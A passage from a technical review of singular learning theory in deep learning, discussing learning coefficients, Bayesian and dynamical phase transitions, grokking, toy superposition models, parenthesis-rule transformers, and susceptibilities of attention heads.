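The k = 2 model therefore fits the weak dependence on the number of circuits, but not the measured level of 8p. The predicted and measured levels differ by less than a factor of two, which could be due to error in the estimates.

Panickssery and Vaintrob also note that a network with several circuits has a much lower loss than the product of its parts would suggest. They expect the learning coefficient to be independent of the number of circuits only in a "goldilocks" range of training settings. They expect it to grow in proportion to the number of circuits when regularisation is strong, which keeps each circuit small, and the estimate to become degenerate when regularisation is weak. So whether the circuits are backups or necessary parts could depend on the training settings.

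*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* found the opposite pattern for neurons. Its networks have one hidden layer of N neurons that square their inputs, and they learn modular addition with squared error. Each neuron has 2p incoming weights and p outgoing weights, and one direction only rescales the neuron. If the neurons are in general position, which rules out special relations between them, the coefficient is

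λ = N(3p − 1)/2.

With p = 53, each neuron adds 79 to λ, so a network with 256 neurons has λ = 20,224, compared with about 424 if λ = 8p. In the experiments, the final estimates of λ grew linearly with both N and p, even though networks of every width learned to generalise. This growth can't continue forever because, for p = 53, there are only 148,877 output values (p² pairs of numbers with p outputs each), and about 940 neurons can already adjust that many independently.

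The choice of loss may explain much of the disagreement. Under squared error, the summed output has to equal a particular number, so changing any neuron raises the loss unless others compensate. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, the score of the right answer only has to be far above the others, and several circuits can each provide enough margin. However, the studies also used different networks, and one varied the number of neurons while the other counted circuits. The formula for squared error also depends on how many distinct neurons contribute to the output. According to the paper, a trained network may not be in general position, in which case its coefficient could be lower.

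In a student project, *Developmental stages in multi problem grokking*, a one-layer transformer learned addition and multiplication modulo 113 together. The proportion of addition problems ranged from 30% to 70%, and the network generalised on the two tasks at different times. If each task had its own parameters, the sum rule would predict a separate fall in the LLC for each, but the estimated LLC fell only once. The two tasks may have shared parameters, but large spikes in the loss also made the estimates noisy enough to hide a second fall.

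## Toy models and the comparison with phases and order parameters

Researchers often describe a sudden change in a network's loss or LLC during training as a phase transition, a term from physics, where it has a precise meaning. If the comparison is close, a network passes through distinct phases with different internal structures, and the geometry of the loss helps to predict when one phase replaces another. The most detailed tests of this comparison use models small enough to analyse exactly.

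### Ice, magnets and free energy

*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), which presents a theory of how one kind of attention head emerges, defines a phase as a large-scale regime with qualitatively stable behaviour. Ice and liquid water, for example, are two phases of the same substance. A control parameter, such as temperature, is a quantity whose change can move a system from one phase to another. An order parameter is a number whose value differs between the phases. For a magnet, the order parameter is the magnetisation, which measures how closely the atoms' magnetic directions line up.

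The stable phase is the one with the lowest free energy. In the simplest case the free energy is E − TS, where E is the energy, T is the temperature and S is the entropy, which grows with the logarithm of the number of microscopic arrangements. Ice has lower energy than liquid water because its molecules are bound in a crystal, but liquid water has higher entropy because its molecules can be arranged in many more ways. Entropy matters more as the temperature rises, and at normal pressure the two phases have equal free energy at 0 °C.

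Melting is a first-order transition, which means that the order parameter jumps. For example, the density rises by about 9% when ice melts. Pure water can stay liquid well below 0 °C, because a growing ice crystal raises the free energy before it lowers it. In a continuous transition, the order parameter changes without a jump, as when the magnetisation of iron falls smoothly to zero as the iron warms towards about 770 °C.

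Phase transitions are perfectly sharp only in the limit of infinitely many particles. If we ignore surface effects, 1,000 water molecules go from ten-to-one odds of being frozen to ten-to-one odds of being liquid over about half a degree of warming. For a gram of water, the same change takes about 10⁻²⁰ of a degree.

### Solutions as phases

In the learning version, a phase is a region of parameters around one solution, and the control parameter is the number of examples, n. *Lecture notes* (2026), an introduction to the statistical physics of neural networks, also uses the number of examples as the control parameter and attributes phase transitions to competition between energy and entropy.

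In the free energy formula, nLₙ corresponds to the energy, and λ log n, which comes from the volume of good parameters, corresponds to the negative entropy. Ignoring smaller terms, a solution whose loss is lower by ΔL and whose LLC is higher by Δλ has more posterior weight than the other solution once n/log n exceeds Δλ/ΔL. The two solutions are in different parts of parameter space, so a typical posterior sample jumps from one to the other at this threshold, much as density jumps when ice melts.

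Learning can also have continuous transitions. Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, vary a different control parameter, the strength of L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights. In a linear network with L layers, the penalty on a feature that the network represents with strength s is proportional to s^(2/L). With two layers, the best s falls smoothly to zero as the penalty increases. With three layers, the penalty rises so steeply near zero that s = 0 is always a local minimum, and the best s jumps to zero from half its unpenalised value.

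### Polygons in a toy model

In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), Chen, Lau and colleagues carried out the test that later work builds on. Superposition means storing more features than a network has dimensions. They adapted a toy model of it that Anthropic researchers had introduced a year earlier. In their version, each input has six features, only one of which is active, with a strength between 0 and 1. The network has to compress the input into two numbers and then reconstruct all six features.

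Each feature has an arrow in the plane, which is its column of the weight matrix, and a bias. That makes 18 parameters. Arrows that point in similar directions interfere with each other, and negative biases suppress some of the interference. Chen and colleagues proved that certain regular polygons of arrows are critical points of the loss, and calculated λ for three of them:

| Configuration | Treatment of the sixth feature | λ | Loss |
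|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | ignored, output zero | 7 | 0.06874 |
| 5+ | ignored, output always 1/12 | 8.5 | 0.06180 |
| 6 | has its own arrow | 8.5 | 0.04819 |

Here λ is half the number of directions in which the loss curves. Rotating all the arrows together never changes the loss, so at most 17 of the 18 directions count, which gives 8.5 for the 6-gon. In the 5-gon, the sixth arrow and its bias can move within limits without changing the loss. This removes three more directions and gives 7. In the 5+ configuration, the sixth arrow must have zero length and its bias must be exactly 1/12, so λ is 8.5 again.

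The 6-gon's loss is 0.02055 lower than the 5-gon's, and its λ is 1.5 higher. Based on these two differences alone, the posterior should start to favor the 6-gon when n/log n reaches 1.5/0.02055, or 73, which happens at about 445 examples. Chen and colleagues predict 601 because they include a term for the prior, a standard normal distribution that gives less weight to the 6-gon's longer arrows. When they sampled the posterior for ten datasets at each sample size, the 6-gon replaced the 5-gon between 600 and 700 examples.

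This agreement depends on which loss Chen and colleagues used for sampling. Their probability model contains a factor of ½ that their loss leaves out. Including it would halve the difference in loss and move the predicted crossing to about 1,300 examples. They probably sampled with the loss as they tabulate it, since the observed switch fits that loss. They warn that below 400 examples their classification of samples becomes uncertain and the formula may not describe the posterior well.

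The 5+ configuration and the 6-gon have the same λ, although one represents five features and the other six. Here λ counts the directions that matter, and fixing a constant guess takes as many directions as representing a feature. The 6-gon has lower loss, so 5+ should never dominate the posterior. By the formula, 5+ overtakes the 5-gon only at about 1,600 examples, when the 6-gon has far more weight than either.

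### Bayesian and dynamical transitions

In a Bayesian transition, posterior weight moves from one region to another as n increases, whereas a dynamical transition occurs within a single training run, which leaves the neighbourhood of one critical point and settles near another. Chen and colleagues looked for dynamical transitions using a fixed set of 1,000 training examples. In one batch of 30 runs that started near a 4-gon, about a quarter had a transition. They started another 400 runs at parameters sampled from the posterior for 100 examples.

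Training paused at losses that matched those of the known critical points. At each transition the loss dropped and the estimated LLC rose, a pattern that Chen and colleagues call "opposing staircases". They proposed the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which holds that for every dynamical transition there is a Bayesian transition between the same two phases. Their free energy calculations suggest a Bayesian counterpart for six of the eight dynamical transitions they list. The calculations are inconclusive for the other two, whose Bayesian counterparts would occur at such small n that minor terms could determine the outcome.

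The converse fails, since no run moved from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, the clearest Bayesian transition in the model. According to the formula with the prior term, at 1,000 examples the 6-gon should have about 1,700 times the posterior weight of the 5-gon. Some runs moved from the 5-gon to 5+ instead, even though 5+ should have only about a thirtieth of the 5-gon's weight. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of transition have no necessary relation, because regions may be far apart or separated by high barriers.

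The number of examples also didn't change during these runs, so it can't have triggered the transitions. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) address this difficulty by taking n to be the amount of data used so far in training. That makes sense when every batch is new, as in their experiments, but not when a network passes over the same 1,000 examples thousands of times. They say the relation between the posterior and the endpoints of gradient training still has to be worked out.

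A more general reply is that gradient descent with small random batches resembles sampling. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* gives conditions under which batch noise makes the parameters behave like samples from a flattened posterior. But one condition is that training runs long enough to reach equilibrium, and a network stuck at a 5-gon has not reached it.

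The staircases also have an explanation that doesn't involve a posterior. Linear networks trained by gradient descent learn the strongest features first and pause near saddle points with successively lower loss and higher rank. Falling loss and rising complexity are therefore weak evidence for the Bayesian account. The specific sample size at which the 6-gon becomes dominant is better evidence, but it concerns only the posterior.

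### Stages in larger networks

Nobody has a list of critical points for a transformer, so Hoogland, Wang and colleagues worked in the opposite direction in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024). They estimated the LLC throughout training, divided the run into stages wherever the curve levelled off, and looked for changes inside the network during each stage. One of their networks was a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters.

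| Training steps | LLC | Change they found |
|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | rises | predicts each word fragment from the previous one |
| 900–6,500 | rises | learns common longer phrases and uses position |
| 6,500–8,500 | falls | heads that attend to the previous position form |
| 8,500–17,000 | rises | induction heads form |
| after 17,000 | – | none |

Their second network had about 50,000 parameters and learned to fit a new linear relation from examples in its input. Its training also had five stages. During the third and fourth, from step 40,000 to step 320,000, the LLC fell and many weights in the normalisation layers shrank to zero. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that the shrinking weights explain part of the fall in the LLC, since the output no longer depends on many of the parameters. They found no significant change in the fifth stage.

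The stages in which the LLC falls don't fit the usual explanation, in which a lower loss makes up for a higher LLC. A lower LLC at constant loss would also reduce the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues consider a full account of these stages an open problem. They present the link with Bayesian transitions as an analogy that suggested where to divide training, and they don't claim that other networks will develop the same way.

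Elliott and colleagues made a more direct prediction for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards. They proved a version of the free energy formula in which the loss is the regret, the amount by which the agent's expected reward falls short of the best possible. They then trained an agent to find cheese on an 11 × 11 grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner more often than elsewhere, so heading for that corner was a simple but imperfect strategy.

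In a typical run, the agent first moved up or left at random. Later it headed for the corner along a fixed route that passed through the cheese where possible, and finally it went straight to the cheese. Each time its behaviour changed, the regret fell and the LLC rose, as predicted. Across 25 runs, the estimated LLC of the first phase was 28.4 ± 5.7. The LLC can also change within a phase. During the last phase it drifted downwards in every run, although the agent's behaviour hardly changed.

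### Grokking as competition between basins

Grokking is the sudden onset of generalisation long after a network has fitted its training data. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* treats it as a move between two basins (regions of low training loss), from one whose solutions memorise to one whose solutions generalise. At equal loss, the posterior favours the basin with the lower LLC. The paper separates which basin the posterior favours from when training moves between them, and explicitly does not equate training time with sample size.

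The main experiment used modular addition with p = 53, a network with 1,024 hidden neurons, and 100 random seeds. On average, the estimated LLC rose to a peak while accuracy on unseen examples was poor, then fell as that accuracy improved. The researchers estimated the LLC from training data alone, so it contained information about generalisation that training accuracy did not.

But the total curvature of the loss, a simpler measurement, gave much of the same information. It rose and fell with the LLC until the network generalised, and diverged from it only afterwards, when the curvature began to rise again. The paper's formulas don't predict the LLC's fall. They give an LLC of at most 26.5 per neuron for a memorising solution, well below the 79 for a generalising one. But the memorising formula treats the first layer as frozen, so the two values aren't comparable. The absolute LLC estimates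 help little here, since they varied by orders of magnitude with the sampler's settings.

If the generalising basin has more posterior weight all along, we still have to explain the delay. There may be a barrier in the way, like the one that keeps supercooled water liquid until something carries it over. Ersoy and Wiesner tested this idea by trapping a three-layer linear network with 170 parameters in a solution where it had learned only one of two features. From a random start, the network learned both features in about 10 passes through the data. It took about 5,500 passes from the trap, and more than 10,000 from a trap where it had learned neither feature.

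In physics, the average time to cross a barrier grows exponentially with the barrier's height divided by the temperature. Here the learning rate divided by the batch size acts as the temperature, because it sets the strength of the noise. When Ersoy and Wiesner varied the learning rate, the logarithm of the escape time followed the predicted straight line (R² = 0.991). The line implied a barrier of about 0.15, but the lowest path out of the trap rises by only 0.003. They attribute the difference to the many other directions in which the parameters can move.

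These experiments show that a barrier can produce a delay like grokking, but not that one causes grokking in ordinary training, where no barrier is set up deliberately. The evidence on that is disputed. According to Ersoy and Wiesner, one group explained grokking as a first-order transition with an entropy barrier, meaning that few parameter settings lead from one solution to the other, while another group found no such barrier and compared grokking to the slow relaxation of glass.

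Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, tested whether the free energy predicts how long grokking takes. Of 500 networks trained on modular addition, 168 grokked. Those whose free energy fell further tended to take less time, but the relation explained little of the variation in grokking time. In 60 runs of the toy model of superposition, even the direction of the relation depended on how the analysis detected transitions.

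The weak result is unsurprising, because the test compared free energies before and after the transition, whereas the speed of a reaction depends mainly on the barrier in between. At normal pressure, for example, diamond has a higher free energy than graphite but turns into graphite too slowly for us to observe. Lakkapragada lists estimating these barriers as a problem for future work.

### Who chooses the order parameter?

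Chen and colleagues measured how much posterior weight each polygon had by counting the positive biases and the corners of the outline around the arrows' tips. They chose these counts because they had already recognised the polygons. λ would not have worked, because it has the same value for the 5+ configuration and the 6-gon. Elliott and colleagues similarly wrote down the strategies that defined their phases, and assigned an agent to a phase if its behaviour was close enough to that phase's strategy. In both cases, the researchers identified the structure themselves and used the theory to predict when it would change.

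Physicists also choose order parameters by insight, so the need for insight here isn't a fault in the comparison, but it limits how far the comparison can support the claim that geometry determines structure. Free energy can rank the polygons once someone has found them, but nobody could work out from the value 8.5 that they should look for a hexagon.

Hoogland and colleagues come closer to discovering phases from geometry, because their method doesn't need a description of the structures in advance. But they chose different measurements of structure for each network, and a researcher who tries enough measurements will find something that changes in almost any long stretch of training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, recommends an order parameter that is connected to the mechanism and is not the quantity we want to explain. Test accuracy alone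 would not meet this standard for grokking.

### What takes the place of many particles?

*From Approximation to Emergence* also objects that grokking experiments usually have no built-in counterpart to the limit of many particles. Without such a limit, a steep curve in one network does not establish a phase transition. Some older models do have one. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) gives the example of associative memories, networks that store patterns and abruptly lose the ability to recall them when they hold too many.

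The free energy formula suggests a partial reply for Bayesian transitions. In the polygon model, the predicted odds go from ten to one for the 5-gon to ten to one for the 6-gon as n rises from about 470 to 730. That is a gradual change, like the melting of a small cluster of molecules. If we keep only the loss and λ terms, the same change in the odds requires n to grow by a fraction of roughly

4.6 / (Δλ · (log n − 1))

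where n is the sample size at the crossing. For two solutions whose coefficients differ by 1,000 and which cross at a million examples, this is about 0.04%. So Δλ acts somewhat like the number of particles, and a transition that involves many parameters at once could be very sharp. This assumes that the neglected terms stay small, which nobody has shown for large networks, and random differences between datasets would also shift the crossing.

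In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested for a large-system limit in networks trained by gradient descent. They trained the networks on addition modulo a prime p, treating p as the system size and keeping the architecture fixed. Their control parameter was the fraction of all possible additions included in the training set. Their order parameter was the ratio of the variance of the network's internal activations along the five strongest directions to the variance along all the others. This ratio is high when the network has organised its activations around a few patterns.

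They trained 50 networks for each combination of 13 primes and 10 training fractions. The change in the order parameter became steeper as the prime p grew. Curves for different primes, plotting a statistic that describes the spread between runs, crossed near the same training fraction, about 0.39. Physicists look for such crossings because a true transition should happen at the same place in systems of every size.

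At a true transition, the fluctuations between runs should also keep growing with the size of the system, whereas in a smooth crossover, which stays gradual at any system size, they should level off. In a follow-up with primes p up to 397, continued growth scored 16.8 points better on the Akaike information criterion, a standard score for comparing models, where a difference of 10 is already large. Bi and colleagues compared only one simple formula for each possibility, and they expect the limited width of the network to interfere if p becomes much larger.

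Bi and colleagues could not determine whether the transition is first-order. One statistic suggested that it is for the two largest primes, but the networks did not split into two distinct groups, as they should when two phases coexist. The order parameter also depends on how many directions it uses. Using three led to the same conclusion, but using ten weakened it. The experiment is good evidence that grokking in this task is more than a steep curve. It does not connect the transition to singular geometry, because they did not measure λ.

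## Different mechanisms with the same outputs

The competing solutions in the polygon model and the cheese maze had different outputs, so researchers could tell them apart by their behaviour. To test whether geometry reflects mechanism as well as behaviour, we need networks that produce the same outputs in different ways.

Two networks may have the same outputs on every possible input, which means they compute the same function. Or they may have the same outputs only on the training data, like a game agent that seeks the coin and one that just moves right. In the second case the networks compute different functions, so a difference in λ might come from the functions rather than the mechanisms.

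### A shared gate

Suppose a network multiplies its input x by a, then multiplies the result by b for its first output and by c for its second. The outputs are abx and acx, and both should always be zero, so the excess loss K is proportional to a²(b² + c²).

The network can output zero in two ways. It can shut the gate that both outputs share (a = 0), or it can switch off both branches (b = c = 0). The function is the same either way, but the hidden value ax differs. It is zero when the gate is shut, and still carries the input when only the branches are off.

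| Solution | K nearby, up to a constant factor | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate shut, b and c not both 0 | a² | 1/2 | 1 |
| Branches off, a not 0 | b² + c² | 1 | 1 |
| Gate shut and branches off | a²(b² + c²) | 1/2 | 1 |

Shutting the gate requires only a = 0, but switching off the branches requires both b = 0 and c = 0. Let a range from −1 to 1 and (b, c) over a disc of radius 1. The volume where a²(b² + c²) ≤ ε is 2π√ε near the shut gate, with b² + c² ≥ 1/4, and 2πε near the switched-off branches, with |a| ≥ 1/2. When ε is one in a million, the volume near the shut gate is 1,000 times the volume near the switched-off branches. The posterior odds in favour of the shut gate therefore grow in proportion to √n. With r branches, they grow as n^((r−1)/2).

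So here too, as with the small Turing machines, a Bayesian learner prefers one mechanism to another that computes exactly the same function.

Gradient descent behaves differently here. With very small steps, a² and b² + c² shrink by the same amount at every moment, so a² − b² − c² stays constant. The gate shuts if a² starts out smaller than b² + c², and the branches switch off if it starts out larger. When the three initial weights are drawn independently from the same normal distribution centred on zero, the gate shuts in about 71% of runs (1/√2), regardless of the number of examples. Levine calls it a central open question whether the geometric account predicts the solutions that gradient descent selects. For this network, the account predicts which solution is more common but not how often it occurs.

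One objection is that both solutions do nothing. We can partly answer it by adding a separate part to the network that does useful work and has its own outputs and parameters. By the sum rule, this raises λ by the same amount in both cases, so the difference of 1/2 remains. But the difference still concerns how the network switches off something it doesn't need, as it did for dead neurons.

Hebbar (2022), in *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, proposed a general explanation for this kind of flatness, which is that networks tend to have more flat directions if they discard information that distinguishes training inputs, especially if they discard it early. The gate fits this explanation because it discards the input before it reaches the branches. But if we reverse the network, so that it computes a(bx₁ + cx₂) from two independent inputs, K is again proportional to a²(b² + c²), and the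 flatter solution, a = 0, now discards the information at the last step. In both networks, the flatter solution is the one that has to meet fewer conditions, regardless of when it discards the information.

A commenter on Hebbar's post also rightly doubted that flatness always indicates lost information. For example, a model that predicts (u + v)x has a flat direction at every solution, even when the correct answer is x and the output preserves the input completely.

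### Two working routes

In the next example, either mechanism can compute the output, and λ is the same for both. Suppose a network predicts (c + ab)x and the right answer is x. The input can reach the output directly, through the weight c, or in two steps, through a and then b. Transformers have similar direct and indirect paths, because they pass a copy of each layer's input around the layer.

One solution uses only the direct route, with c = 1 and a = b = 0. Another uses only the two-step route, with c = 0 and a = b = 1. Cutting the connection a does not change the first network's output but reduces the second's to zero, so by the usual standards of interpretability the two networks use different mechanisms.

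But K is proportional to (c + ab − 1)², so if we replace the coordinate c with s = c + ab − 1, K is proportional to s² near every solution. Every solution therefore has λ = 1/2 and m = 1, and all the germs are the same up to a smooth change of coordinates. We can also turn one mechanism into the other without raising the loss, by setting a = b = t and c = 1 − t² and moving t from 0 to 1. If germs related by a smooth change of coordinates count as having the same geometry, this refutes the claim that structure supervenes on geometry.

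Weight-refined coefficients, which let one weight move while the others stay frozen, do better:

| Solution | All move | Only a | Only b | Only c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct: a = b = 0, c = 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Two-step: a = b = 1, c = 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Nearly direct: a = b = 0.01, c = 0.9999 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the last row, the two-step route carries only a ten-thousandth of the output, yet the exact coefficients match those of the pure two-step network. The coefficients jump as soon as t leaves zero, even though the mechanism changes gradually along the path.

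### One mechanism with different coefficients

The opposite problem occurs in the gate network. Suppose both branches are off. If a = 0, then λ = 1/2, but if a = 0.001, then λ = 1. Few people would say the second network has a new mechanism, since it differs only in passing a thousandth of its input to branches whose output doesn't depend on it.

Measuring the coefficient at a chosen tolerance, as Bushnaq and colleagues do, helps in cases like this. At a = 0.001 the loss rises by at most about a millionth when only b and c move, so at tolerances well above that the two networks look alike. Bushnaq and colleagues want this because transformers trained on modular addition can contain parts whose removal lowers the loss, and they would like to count two such networks as the same if they behave identically once those parts are removed. How to choose the tolerance is an open problem, but they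 suggest the variation between training runs as a guide.

Comparisons between networks of different widths are harder to interpret. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* interprets the growth of the LLC with width as evidence that a wide network is not simply a small one plus redundant neurons. That seems right for those networks, but the growth doesn't show that the algorithm itself changed, because spreading one algorithm over more neurons would also raise the LLC if every neuron contributed.

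Modular addition looks like a good place to study the first kind of agreement in trained networks, because we can check all p² possible inputs. Some trained networks use the clock algorithm, and others use the less intuitive pizza algorithm. We could compare their LLCs within one architecture, but we would have to match their output probabilities as well as their answers, since two networks that both pick the right number can still be different functions.

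Researchers also disagree about whether the algorithms really differ. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the seemingly different solutions all implement one abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. If so, a difference in λ between clock and pizza networks would distinguish two versions of the same algorithm.

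### Agreement on the training data only

Networks that agree only on the training data are the greater worry for AI safety. *You Are What You Eat* argues that networks with equivalent training performance can compute their outputs in essentially different ways and therefore generalise differently, so standard evaluations can't guarantee safety.

Equal training loss is an even weaker condition than equal outputs on the training data. For example, if a model outputs cos θ and sin θ and both right answers are zero, its squared error is 1 for every θ, so the loss is flat even though the outputs change. The behavioural loss of Bushnaq and colleagues would rise as θ changes, because it measures changes in the outputs themselves. But they compute it on the training inputs, so it can't distinguish two networks whose outputs differ only on other inputs.

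A study of sorting shows how hard a fair comparison is. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers with two attention heads to sort lists of ten numbers between 0 and 50. With ordinary random lists, each head copied its own ranges of numbers. When the training lists had smaller gaps between neighbouring numbers (2.2 on average instead of 4.7), one head copied all the numbers and the other weakly suppressed copying.

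The second arrangement had a considerably lower LLC. However, Urdshals and Urdshals estimated each network's LLC on its own training distribution, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the arrangement rather than the data. The suppressing network also did much worse on lists with larger gaps, so the two networks don't compute the same function.

In the runs on ordinary lists, which avoid the problem of different data, the LLC fell as the heads divided up the numbers. But it also fell slightly in a network with only one head, where no such division was possible.

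### Two rules for parentheses

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, designed a cleaner case. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of parentheses, using data that fit two rules equally well:

- Equal counts: accept a string if it has as many opening as closing parentheses.
- Nesting: accept it if, in addition, no closing parenthesis comes before its partner.

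The string `)(` has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses but is not properly nested. Li and colleagues left all such strings out of the training data, then tested networks on 1,000 of them. The out-of-distribution accuracy is the share of these strings that a network rejects, so it is near 1 for a network that checks nesting and near 0 for one that only checks for equal counts.

Most networks clustered around one rule or the other. A third, smaller cluster classified ordinary strings correctly but behaved on the test strings as if only the first symbol mattered. The networks in this cluster all had one layer and were trained without weight decay, which penalizes large weights.

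No one-layer network learned the nesting rule. Weight decay favoured the nesting rule in two-layer networks and the equal-count rule in three-layer networks, so neither rule is simpler for every architecture. Networks with the same architecture and settings could also learn different rules depending on the random seed.

Networks that followed the nesting rule could still differ internally. In some, certain heads attended to the places where a string broke the rule. In others, what a head attended to depended on how the string ended. When Li and colleagues forced every head to spread its attention evenly, accuracy on the test strings fell in networks with the first kind of head and rose in networks with the second, although accuracy on ordinary strings hardly changed. "Nesting" therefore describes a rule that several mechanisms can implement, at least approximately.

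### Choosing the rule by changing the data

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) tried to control which of two rules a network learns. When the losses are equal, the posterior favours the rule with the lower LLC, so they reasoned that adding examples that raise one rule's LLC should promote the other.

To find such examples, Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities, which here measure how a solution's LLC changes when one training string gets slightly more weight. A string's susceptibility gap is the difference between its effects on nesting networks and on equal-count networks. They measured susceptibilities for 1,024 strings on 30 of the networks that Li and colleagues had trained. They calculated the gap from the three networks with the highest out-of-distribution accuracy (about 0.91) and the three with the lowest (0.11 or less).

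Two types of string that both rules reject stood out. "Almost nested" strings are correctly nested except for two extra closing parentheses at the end, as in (()))). "Almost equal" strings have two more parentheses of one kind than the other and tend to have more closing than opening parentheses partway through, as in ))(). The researchers wrote a procedure for producing each type, generated thousands of new strings, and substituted them for ordinary rejected strings.

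They then estimated the LLCs of 15 existing networks on each dataset and trained 100 new networks per dataset with different seeds and data orders.

| Training data | LLC of nesting networks | LLC of equal-count networks | Mean out-of-distribution accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.310 |
| More almost nested strings | rises substantially | hardly changes | 0.004 |
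| More almost equal strings | falls a lot | falls a little | 0.497 |

The first intervention worked as planned. It raised the LLC of nesting, and all 100 new networks learned equal counts.

The second change was supposed to raise the LLC of equal counts. Instead the LLC fell in all the networks, and fell most in those that used nesting. The new networks still shifted towards nesting, which fits the measured change in the difference between the LLCs, but the prediction about how this would happen was wrong. Wang and Murfet suggest that their changes to the data may have been too large for a theory of small perturbations. Almost nested strings replaced more than a third of the rejected strings, and almost equal ones replaced about two thirds.

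### Was it the learning coefficient?

The two rules are different functions, so the experiment can't show whether λ separates mechanisms that agree on every input. It does show that, in networks trained in the usual way, measurements on ordinary training strings can identify data that change how a network generalises. This is useful evidence for the heuristic reading.

It is weaker evidence that λ caused the change, because the network also learns something directly from the new strings. The recipe for almost equal strings, if read literally, makes every one start with a closing parenthesis, while almost nested strings nearly always start with an opening one. About half of the rejected strings in the original data start with a closing parenthesis. Based on the numbers of strings Wang and Murfet removed and added, this share falls to about 32% in the almost nested data and rises to about 85%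 in the almost equal data.

So detecting early violations helps a network on the second dataset and is less useful on the first. This account predicts both shifts without using λ. It also makes the average of 0.497 hard to interpret. A network that used only the first symbol would reject about 55% of test strings of length 20, so an average near one half needn't mean that half the networks learned nesting.

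The results on the original data are also hard for the Bayesian account to explain. With 200,000 training strings, a difference of 1 in λ should make the rule with the lower λ about 200,000 times as likely as the other, if the losses are equal and we ignore the smaller terms. Yet training the same architecture on the same data produced networks of both kinds. The two LLCs might be almost equal, or the smaller terms might cancel the difference. But the gate network shows that the starting weights can decide the outcome even when the posterior puts clearly more probability on one solution. Wang and Murfet themselves treat the link between training and the posterior as a hypothesis.

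Two rules that classify every string correctly can have different losses, since the networks output probabilities. A difference of 0.0001 in loss per string changes the log odds by 20 over 200,000 strings, as much as a difference of 1.6 in λ. The new data could have changed the losses as well as the LLCs.

A better control would compare datasets that match in share of accepted strings, first symbols, amount of duplication and the loss of each rule, but differ in their effect on the LLCs. If the networks still shifted in the predicted direction, the direct explanation would be much less plausible. A dataset with as many duplicated strings but no susceptibility gap would serve as a placebo.

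Another test would vary the number of layers instead of the data. Li and colleagues found that two-layer networks tend towards nesting more than three-layer networks do. If λ explains this, the LLC of nesting relative to that of equal counts should be lower in two-layer networks than in three-layer ones, when measured on the same strings and with the same weight decay. Wang and Murfet compared the LLCs of 15 networks, all with three layers, but the 30 networks they started with also included two-layer ones.

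## Measurements in language models: many responses instead of one number

Wang and Murfet studied networks that classify parentheses, and measured how each training string changed the LLC of a whole network. A language model runs many procedures at once, and researchers can't tell from one number for the whole network which part carries out which procedure. They therefore measure each part separately, and measure how it responds to different pieces of text.

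In their 2024 work on refined LLCs, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues studied the individual attention heads of a small transformer with about 3 million parameters and two layers of eight heads each. Two heads in the second layer were induction heads. If a text contains "Prior Art" and later "Prior", an induction head raises the probability that "Art" comes next. Three heads in the first layer passed the induction heads information about the current and previous tokens (the words or word fragments a language model reads). These five heads formed the induction circuit. The other six heads in the second layer mainly predicted common phrases.

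The final LLCs of the two induction heads differed only on code, so it makes sense to measure each head on many kinds of text.

### One component's response to one token

*Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to single tokens. It defines the susceptibility of a component C, such as an attention head, to a token y in a context x. This susceptibility measures how the component's average excess loss would change if that token had slightly more weight in the data.

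The measurement uses a random walk around the trained parameters w*, like the one that Lau and colleagues use to estimate the LLC. Let φ(w) = L(w) − L(w*) be the excess loss when only C's weights move, and let ℓ(w) = −log p(y|x, w) be the loss on the chosen token. The susceptibility is then a covariance over the sampled parameters:

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

Mixing a small fraction h of the chosen token into the data adds h(ℓ − L) to the loss, which multiplies the posterior weight of each parameter setting by about 1 − nβh(ℓ − L). Settings where the token's loss is unusually high lose weight, and the average of φ changes by −nβh · Cov(φ, ℓ − L). Dividing this change by nβh gives the formula. Researchers can therefore use samples drawn with the original data to estimate the effects of many small changes to that data.

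Suppose the component is a single weight v with trained value 0, and moving it raises the average loss by v² and the chosen token's loss by pv + qv². If the sampled values of v are normally distributed around 0 with variance s, then

χ = 2(1 − q)s².

The slope p drops out because the contributions from positive and negative values of v cancel, so only the difference in curvature remains. If moving v harms the token's prediction three times as much as it harms the average prediction (q = 3), then χ = −4s². If moving v in either direction helps the token's prediction (q = −1), then χ = 4s².

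Baker and colleagues first subtract each head's average over all tokens. They then interpret a negative value as the component "expressing" the pattern that the token follows, and a positive value as "suppressing" it. Wang and Murfet found that before this subtraction, all the heads' susceptibilities to induction patterns were positive and differed only in size. Whether a head counts as expressing a pattern therefore depends on how it responds to other tokens.

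### Pairing tokens with heads

The susceptibilities form a matrix with one row per token and one column per head. A singular value decomposition writes this matrix as a sum of parts, each of which pairs a pattern across tokens with a pattern across heads. Here is a small made-up example:

| | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Word endings | 3 | 1 |
| Repeated phrases | 1 | 3 |

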